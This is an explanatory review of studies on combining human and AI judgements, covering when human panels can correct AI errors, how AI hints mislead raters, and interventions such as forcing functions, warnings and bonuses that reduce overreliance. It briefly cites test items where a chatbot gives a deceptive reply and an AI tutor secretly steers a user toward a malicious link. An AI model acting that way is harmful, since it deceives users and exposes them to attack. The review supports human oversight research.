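People and AI together can score low because the people had nothing to add, or because what they could add went unused. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by collecting answers from people and AI independently. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and covered, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which statements about a culture were true. The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

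In one study, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. For each item, three raters answered without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. Each group of three was a panel, and its most common answer counted as the panel's answer. Panels without help were almost as accurate as Sonnet.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel right** | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
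| **Panel wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because switching to the panel's answer on those items would correct an error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because switching there would introduce one. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would score

AI's accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

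Choosing between the person's answers and the AI's can raise accuracy above the better of the two by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 12.7 points here. With Gemini, a perfect chooser would score 76.6%.

The opportunity depends on how much the errors overlap. If the panels and Sonnet had made errors independently, both would have been wrong on 13% of items instead of 22%, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. A partner's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the partner can add.

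| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers alone** | 75 | 65 |
| **AI errors she can correct** | 5 | 12 |
| **Right AI answers she would spoil** | 10 | 27 |
| **Perfect chooser's score** | 85 | 92 |

The second person is less accurate but could add more, because she is right on more of the questions the AI gets wrong. She is also riskier to work with, since settling every disagreement by coin toss would lower the score to 72.5 with her, compared with 77.5 with the first person. Human correction is most valuable when people make few errors and those errors differ from the AI's.

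Shi and colleagues found that a less accurate partner can be more useful. The panels were less accurate than Gemini overall but corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

The perfect chooser's score is an upper limit that no real method is likely to reach, because it includes lucky guesses and nobody can tell in advance which guesses will be lucky. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of an AI's errors, so a coin paired with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time would have an opportunity of about 17%. Some of the panels' 12.7% must be luck too.

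Consistent patterns are better evidence that people know something the AI doesn't. On one set of household robot tasks, the panels refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the panels accepted. Part of this was general caution, since the panels also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that they accepted. Even so, the panels were right in 49 of these 66 disagreements.

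The researchers also wanted tasks that left room for improvement, so they reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70%.

### How a flat average hides two opposite effects

In one form of help, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing how confident it was. Panels scored about the same with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%), because it had large, opposite effects on the items Sonnet got right and the items it got wrong, and these nearly cancelled out.

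| Panel accuracy | Without help | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Items Sonnet got right** | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| **Items Sonnet got wrong** | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **All items** | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Per hundred items, the help gave the panel about five more right answers where Sonnet was right and five to six fewer where Sonnet was wrong. If the panel's answer is final, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. But if someone already has Sonnet's answers and wants the panel to catch its errors, the gains don't help, because Sonnet already had those answers right. The losses would lower the best possible score, reached by always picking the right answer when either Sonnet or the panel has it, from 78% to about 72%.

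The other form of help raised the panels' accuracy but made them less useful as a check on Gemini. Gemini split each task into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall panel accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions about culture, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so raters spent most of their time reviewing its work.

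Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. The raters who got help may therefore have differed from those who did not. Lower ability probably doesn't explain the lost corrections, though, because less able raters should also have done worse on the items Sonnet got right, and the raters who got help did better on those.

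The effect also depended heavily on the task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that required searching. The models could search the web when they answered those questions alone, but not when they helped the raters, so their help was probably worse than their own answers.

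One item shows how plausible reasons can mislead people. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and it chose an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information on that. All three raters without help recognised this reply as deceptive. Sonnet's candidate interpretations included both that the reply was deceptive and that it was simply true, and two of the three raters with help chose "simply true".

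When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but the list also contained a right one, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They could not see Sonnet's ranking, so the wrong answers it ranked first probably seemed convincing to them too.

### Choosing automatically between person and AI

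If people struggle to combine their answers with an AI's, a program might choose for them. Shi and colleagues tested rules that pick the more confident side, use the person's answer when the AI's confidence is low, or estimate from both confidence ratings how likely each side is to be right. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, and counted only the rule that worked best for each. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI alone.

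Choosing between Sonnet and unassisted panels worked slightly better when the researchers pooled all the test items. It raised accuracy from 67% to 68%, and choosing perfectly would have raised it to 79%.

Questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to the questions about culture, and only one of Sonnet and the panel was right, the panel was right 33 times and Sonnet 17. In the same situation on a set of reasoning puzzles, the panel was right 11 times and Sonnet 17. Sonnet's inconsistency was therefore a reason to ask people about the culture questions, but a reason not to ask them about the puzzles.

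AI can also be consistently wrong. In 39 cases involving unsafe household tasks, the panels were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. A program that chose by consistency therefore kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

For the questions about culture, each of which had four statements to mark true or false, a simple rule would have worked better: follow the panel when Sonnet marked more than one statement true, and follow Sonnet when it marked exactly one. In cases where only one of the two was right, the panel was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and the panel 20. But the rule works mostly because 93% of the test's questions had exactly one true statement. Telling Sonnet that might have fixed many of the same errors without any people.

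### When hints help, mislead or go unused

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, looked at how hints work on individual questions. It used GPT-5-mini and 1,886 items that tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On the test items used for choosing automatically between panel and AI answers, panels were right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 68.9%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5-mini alone that was too small for the study to detect reliably.

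The researchers then gave a separate group of people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. They did this only for questions on which the AI had little confidence, where human judgement should matter most.

| Individual accuracy on 122 test questions | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (46 questions)** | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| **AI wrong (76 questions)** | 19.3% | 24.6% |
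| **All** | 28.4% | 38.3% |

People with hints did about as well as GPT-5-mini alone, which scored 37.7%. Two thirds of their improvement came from questions the AI got right, and the gain on the questions it got wrong could be due to chance. Unlike Sonnet's candidates in the later study, these hints did not reduce the number of AI errors people corrected. But people working alone had scored only 19% on the questions the AI got wrong, so their score had less room to fall.

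Xu and colleagues also read through the questions where the hints had helped, misled or gone unused.

| | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| **A hint was right and the panel gained from it** | 24 |
| **A hint was right but the panel did not use it** | 20 |
| **Both hints were wrong and the panel was right anyway** | 18 |
| **Both hints were wrong and misled the panel** | 15 |

Correct hints helped most when they made an answer easier to check. Ten of the 24 successes involved questions about long stories, where people knew from the hint what to look for. Even a wrong hint could be useful if it was close to the truth and easy to correct.

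Hints misled people on tedious tasks, such as working through a long logical expression, where copying an answer saved a lot of effort. They also misled people about humour, which people may understand better than the AI does. Eight of the 15 cases were factual questions that people without hints had answered correctly.

People seem to have ignored correct hints when they had already formed a firm opinion from reading the text. On some puzzles and science questions, the correct answer was often the second of the two hints, and Xu and colleagues suspect that people gave the first too much weight. Order can't be the whole explanation, because raters in the later study missed correct answers even though Sonnet's candidates appeared in random order. The numbers are too small to tell how common each pattern is.

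Splitting tasks into parts had a different problem. People can't correct an error if the AI leaves out the question that would reveal it. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and people had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini split this task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. With this method, the answers to all 17 deception questions in the test were wrong.

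### What happens as AI gets stronger

GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have stronger successors. The opportunity for people to improve on an AI's answers cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so it tends to shrink as AI improves. Suppose Sonnet improved but the panels still corrected 36.7% of its errors and got 76.3% of the other items right.

| AI's accuracy | Only the panel right | Only the AI right | Perfect chooser |
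|---|---|---|---|
| **65.3%** | 12.7% | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| **80%** | 7.3% | 19.0% | 87.3% |
| **95%** | 1.8% | 22.6% | 96.8% |

At 95%, the panel would be right in only about one in 13 of these disagreements, so anyone who often sided with it would make the results worse. People could still remove more than a third of the AI's remaining errors, but they would have to settle about 13 disagreements to correct each one. That effort may be worthwhile in a cancer clinic but not in a spelling check.

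The panels might not keep correcting the same share of errors. If developers first fix the mistakes that people can easily see, the rest will be harder to catch. The meta-analyses also suggest there will be less synergy, because losses in the 2024 analysis were largest where the AI was stronger, and AI is becoming stronger than people at more tasks. Even so, people's performance with AI can keep rising while it falls further behind the AI's own. In both analyses, people gained more over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were.

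AI developers could slow this decline by making it clearer when their systems are likely to be wrong. In Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment, more informative AI confidence made synergy more likely.

People can also improve, which may change the help they need. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the same pool of raters checked facts in several rounds, and their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Automatically choosing between their answers and an AI's by confidence then gave 90.3% accuracy, better than either alone. But the AI help that had worked best earlier no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

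### Information the AI does not have

People may keep adding something as AI improves if they have information that it lacks. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that traces synergy to differences in ability and information. A better model can remove a person's advantage in ability, but an advantage in information lasts until someone gives the AI the missing facts. For example, even an AI that reads medical records perfectly can't account for a symptom that nobody wrote down.

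*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical model of when a person and an AI together beat the better of the two. In the model, people get some benefit from an AI's advice but also misuse it, so a strong enough AI does better alone. If the person and the AI share little information, the pair can beat both at every level of AI ability up to that point. If they share a lot, a weak AI does more harm than good, and the pair can beat both only when the AI is of middling ability. That range narrows as they share more information.

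Different information helps only if it leads to different errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how people's and AI's errors must be related for combining their forecasts to help. It finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on several forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make errors that offset people's has little effect.

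Having extra information doesn't mean that a person should make the final decision. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had such information but combined it poorly with the AI's predictions. A radiologist could instead give the AI a fact such as a patient's cough and let it factor that in. Whether any improvement counts as synergy would depend on what the AI has when it is tested alone. If it has only the X-ray, the improvement from adding the cough counts as the radiologist's contribution. It counts as the AI's if the researchers include the cough in that test too.

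## What helps people rely on AI at the right times

Many interventions stop people from following some of an AI's wrong suggestions. The main objection is that they add friction, which may make people follow the AI less whether it is right or wrong. In a review of experiments, Raees and Papangelis found mixed results for the most common interventions.

### Better judgement or general caution

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and two interventions each cut the share of wrong suggestions they follow from 70% to 50%.

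| | Follow right suggestions | Follow wrong suggestions | d′ | Right answers per 100 if the AI is right 80% of the time | Right answers per 100 if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | 78 | 60 |
| **General caution** | 78% | 50% | 0.77 | 72 | 64 |
| **Better discrimination** | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 82 | 70 |

Here d′ measures how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, with following a right suggestion counted as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm. General caution leaves d′ almost unchanged, because people follow fewer right suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones.

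Many experiments make half of the AI's suggestions wrong. In such an experiment, being more cautious about all suggestions would raise people's score from 60 to 64, which looks like an improvement. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower their score from 78 to 72. Subtracting the rate at which people follow wrong suggestions from the rate at which they follow right ones is also misleading, because general caution widens that gap from 20 points to 28 without improving people's judgement.

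A more reliable test starts with how much less often people follow wrong suggestions. From that drop, one can calculate how much less often they would follow right suggestions if they had only become more cautious. If the actual drop for right suggestions is smaller, their judgement probably improved. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that d′ describes people's choices well. It also needs both rates, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* makes easy to find by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately.

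### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others had one of three forcing functions, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer before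 seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who picked the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, so forcing undid about half the harm. But across all meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%).

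The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. General caution alone would have lowered it to about 57%, so people's judgement probably improved somewhat. But if they behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

The experiment found no detectable difference between the three kinds of forcing, so it can't show which is best. They would add very different amounts of time, though. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to a hundred decisions, while a button adds almost nothing for people who never press it. Participants found the AI more complex with forcing than without it (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who most wanted to use a system tended to do worse with it when its suggestions were wrong.

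In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, psychologist Giuseppe Riva says he expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction than ordinary users, who typically abandon demanding systems. The article also reports that forcing people to think helped most among those who already enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca's group has since built a system that asks people questions to estimate how much they will rely on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily.

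Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

### When to show the advice

The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts followed slightly fewer of its wrong suggestions, but also slightly fewer of its right ones. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways to reduce reliance on wrong suggestions without reducing reliance on right ones. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, but participants knew only that it could make mistakes.

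In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. People followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were undecided. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed some of its help. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the answer appeared immediately or only on request.

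In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but for some pairs of faces they saw its similarity score only if they asked. They asked for 13% of these scores. People who asked were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right, which suggests that they asked because they already doubted its answer. The people who use a request button may therefore be undecided or sceptical, depending on what it offers.

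The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they answered alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They switched in 44% of these disagreements, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did, perhaps partly because this AI was much more accurate.

| Share of all face pairs | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
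| **Rejected right advice** | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| **Accepted wrong advice** | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| **Made the AI's mistake unprompted and saw no advice** | – | 1.9% |
| **All errors** | 7.7% | 6.8% |

In the second row, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer for 2.8% of all pairs, more than when they saw the advice right away. Over-reliance seems to fall by more than half in that row, but the measure leaves out cases where a person made the same mistake as the AI, because without a disagreement there was no advice to accept.

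Showing the AI's answer only when it disagreed with the person's own raised the share of right AI answers that people ended up with from 94% to 96%, and the share of wrong ones from 28% to 38%. People became less cautious about AI answers in general, while their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones hardly changed (d′ went from 2.1 to 2.0). This may be because an answer that appears only when it contradicts yours is itself a hint that you are wrong. The difference in total errors was small enough to be due to chance, and each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each condition.

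Showing advice only after disagreements meant that people had to consider it for only about 15% of the pairs, but they had to answer every pair alone first. A system could catch some of the shared mistakes by occasionally asking people to look again when they and the AI agree, but the experiment did not test this.

### Asking people to reflect afterwards

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) randomly assigned 342 Chinese undergraduates to work alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a short reflection prompt. Students answered each question and rated their confidence before consulting ChatGPT, and could ask it up to two follow-up questions. The reflection prompt appeared after the conversation, just before students gave their final answer.

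Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without the prompt and 39.7% with it. They also became better at recognising how much they had relied on the AI, with the average score on Ren's measure of the match between perceived and actual reliance rising from 0.41 to 0.59.

Ren concludes that reflection helped students tell right AI advice from wrong and did not lead them to reject AI advice wholesale. The second point does not establish the first, because people can become much more cautious and still follow most right advice. Suppose students without the prompt had followed 85% of right recommendations. If the prompt had only made students more cautious in general, by enough to explain why they followed fewer wrong recommendations, they would have followed about 68% of right ones, which is far from wholesale rejection. Reflection would have helped them tell right advice from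 wrong only if they had followed clearly more than 68%.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six decision aids on people planning meals for diabetes, with 18 people per aid. Before any aid appeared, people abandoned 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right. Showing people how confident the AI was improved their accuracy. Asking them to reflect on its suggestion or state their own confidence did not detectably improve it, but a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed in such small groups.

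### Evidence without a verdict

A designer can change what people see instead of slowing them down. The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* tested which parts of an AI's work help people most. Its AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 raters each saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores, and the AI judged 60.5% of them correctly.

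| Rater accuracy | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and quotations, no verdict** | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who saw the evidence without the AI's verdict did better on the sentences the AI judged correctly and no worse on the ones it got wrong, which is what better discrimination between correct and incorrect verdicts should produce. If agreeing with the hidden verdict counts as following it, d′, a measure of this discrimination, rises from about 0.85 to 1.2.

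Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, to about 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference in either case, and neither did showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict.

Showing people evidence may help because the evidence can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. If an AI finds a quotation with the correct date but misreads it, a rater who sees only the quotation can still get the date right. Showing evidence would not protect people from an AI that finds only misleading sources. Reading quotations also takes more work than reading a verdict, so evidence probably suits fact-checking better than decisions that people must make in seconds.

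Accuracy over the whole set was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and raters with evidence decided the rest. It was 89.3% when the raters were unaided, and 87.7% when the AI decided every case. The evidence may not account for the whole 2-point gain over unaided raters, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and the pool of raters improved with practice.

### Warnings

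Most chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. In a pilot study reported in *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's warning more noticeable. People then took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work. Schneider and Kharlamova take this as a sign of better monitoring, but people can take longer without judging any better. A warning that looks the same beside every answer also doesn't show which answers are wrong, so unless it prompts people to check, any effect it has is likely to be general caution.

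A warning that varies from case to case can help more than one that stays the same. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work with or without such a warning. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. The warning group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, which was averaged from three other language models.

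Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the warning group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is promising and the task was realistic, but the overall score combines cases with right and wrong recommendations. Because half of the recommendations were wrong, being more cautious about all of them could raise the average score, as in the invented example. The traffic light gave physicians a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but the trial can't separate its effect from that of the general accuracy figure.

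The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. AI systems tend to make similar errors, so other models are more likely to miss a mistake ChatGPT makes by itself than one researchers insert by hand. The traffic light would then be green beside some wrong answers, and physicians might check those less carefully than they would without it.

Showing people how uncertain an AI is helps only as far as its confidence scores are reliable, as in the dot-counting experiment by Li and Steyvers.

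### Paying people to think

To offset the effort that can make it worthwhile to accept a less accurate AI's answer, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for solving a problem independently and getting it right. With the bonus, a rational person should accept the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance + (bonus × her own chance − effort) / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

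Suppose a user gains 60 for a right answer and loses 40 for a wrong one. Working alone takes effort worth 10 and gives her a 50% chance of being right. A bonus of 20 for being right on her own exactly offsets her effort, on average, so she should follow her own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right. A bonus of 40 is too large, because she would do better working alone even if the AI were up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

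Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. People saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or identified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for each image they correctly identified themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only when the AI had low confidence.

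| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer directly** | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| **Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer** | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| **Accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

An independent answer that is right earns the bonus even if it matches the AI's, so the scheme does not pay people to disagree with the AI. But a right answer earns more if the person reaches it by pressing "solve", which gives people a reason to press that button even when they intend to copy the AI. Some participants said they did this. Others who gave the AI's answer had presumably worked it out themselves, so the second row overstates how often people copied the AI.

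The bonuses clearly changed which button people pressed, but they may not have improved decisions. Holstein and colleagues report the third group's gain of 1 percentage point as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally be well within chance. The most encouraging result was that accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus on images that people usually identify better than the AI, but by the same standard this could also be due to chance.

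On images that the AI usually identified better, the targeted bonus lowered direct acceptance from 73% to 52%. Accuracy on these images still rose from 81% to 87%, perhaps because people who chose to identify them themselves often gave the AI's answer anyway. How often people press "accept" is therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on the AI.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16 correct answers in five minutes without a bonus, 17 with a bonus on every image and 15 with the targeted bonus. An employer who needs many decisions quickly could therefore get fewer correct ones by paying for independent thought.

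A simpler option is to increase the reward for right decisions and the penalty for wrong ones. If both were ten times larger in the example, saving effort worth 10 would justify accepting an AI that is at most 1 point less accurate than the person, instead of 10. With no bonus, people would have no reason to prefer one button to the other. Paying for accuracy, along with feedback in one case, made people more careful in the trick-question and film-detail experiments, though they still followed many wrong answers. Outside experiments, someone has to know which decisions were right before paying for them.

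### Training and "boosting"

Training could help where nobody has redesigned the AI's interface. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging and revising prompts and answers. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

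| | No workshop (40 students) | Workshop (76 students) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a good prompt** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Accepted a poor prompt** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt** | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Students who took the workshop accepted 74% of the chatbot's answers to good prompts. If general caution alone explained why they accepted fewer answers to poor prompts, that figure would have been about 66%, which suggests some real improvement in judgement. But the workshop's effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between good and poor prompts, so the students may simply have become more cautious. Their correctness ratings are better evidence that they judged the answers more accurately, because those ratings depended significantly more on whether the prompt had been good. They also scored slightly higher on the problems.

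The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed before the workshop. Clerc and colleagues also excluded 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those students were less engaged than the rest, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, one group of physicians in Pakistan could consult AI recommendations without errors, and another could consult recommendations that included some. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. It concludes that this "isn't an education problem". But every physician in the trial had received AI training,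 so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without that training.

Other proposals aim to give people simple habits that they can use with any AI, an approach that psychologists call boosting. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits for four points in a conversation:

- Before starting, decide whether the AI is acting as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner.
- When confidence rises, ask the AI for the strongest counterargument.
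- After rephrasing the same question several times, stop or look at the problem from another angle.
- Before acting, make at least one independent check if the stakes are high, and wait before making a major decision.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have not tested whether these proposals improve decisions. The last habit has one clear advantage over advice to "think critically", because a rule such as "if a mistake would be costly, consult an independent source" works even for people who feel no doubt, provided they recognise the stakes and remember the rule. The second habit may be less reliable, because an AI can argue persuasively against a right answer as well as a wrong one.

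### Whether the gains last

Most of these experiments measured people's decisions during the intervention or soon after it. Even the school workshop's test came only two days later. An intervention could therefore look effective in these studies even if people stop noticing it after a week, as many do with repeated warnings.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a benefit remains after people lose access to the AI. In the study, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most could use an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants read feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next time. Some earned fewer points for a right answer if they had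 asked for more help.

Without the points scheme, feedback reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the full answer from 18% to 13%. Average test scores were 67% with feedback and 62% without. With the scheme, people asked for the full answer on 10% of problems if they got feedback and 15% if they didn't, and their average scores were 64% and 58%. People who got feedback did not report more mental effort. The points had no detectable effect on requests for the full answer or on test scores, perhaps because people couldn't exchange them for money.

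This experiment measured a different kind of reliance, which was how much of the practice people left to the assistant. They did not have to detect errors, because the assistant's answers were right. Feedback improved their choice of how much to do themselves, but it did not make their confidence a better guide to which of their test answers were right. The test came straight after practice, so the benefit may have faded within days.

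Keeping up their own skills helps people catch AI errors later. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without AI after months of using it. They also cite a school experiment in which students who practised with unrestricted ChatGPT later did worse in an exam, while a version that gave hints instead of answers prevented this loss. However, withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and people can often get the answer from another chatbot.

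An intervention can also stop working because people improve. In the fact-checking study, showing raters evidence without a verdict no longer made a detectable difference once they had more practice. A team using such a tool would therefore need to have some raters work without it occasionally to check whether it still helps.
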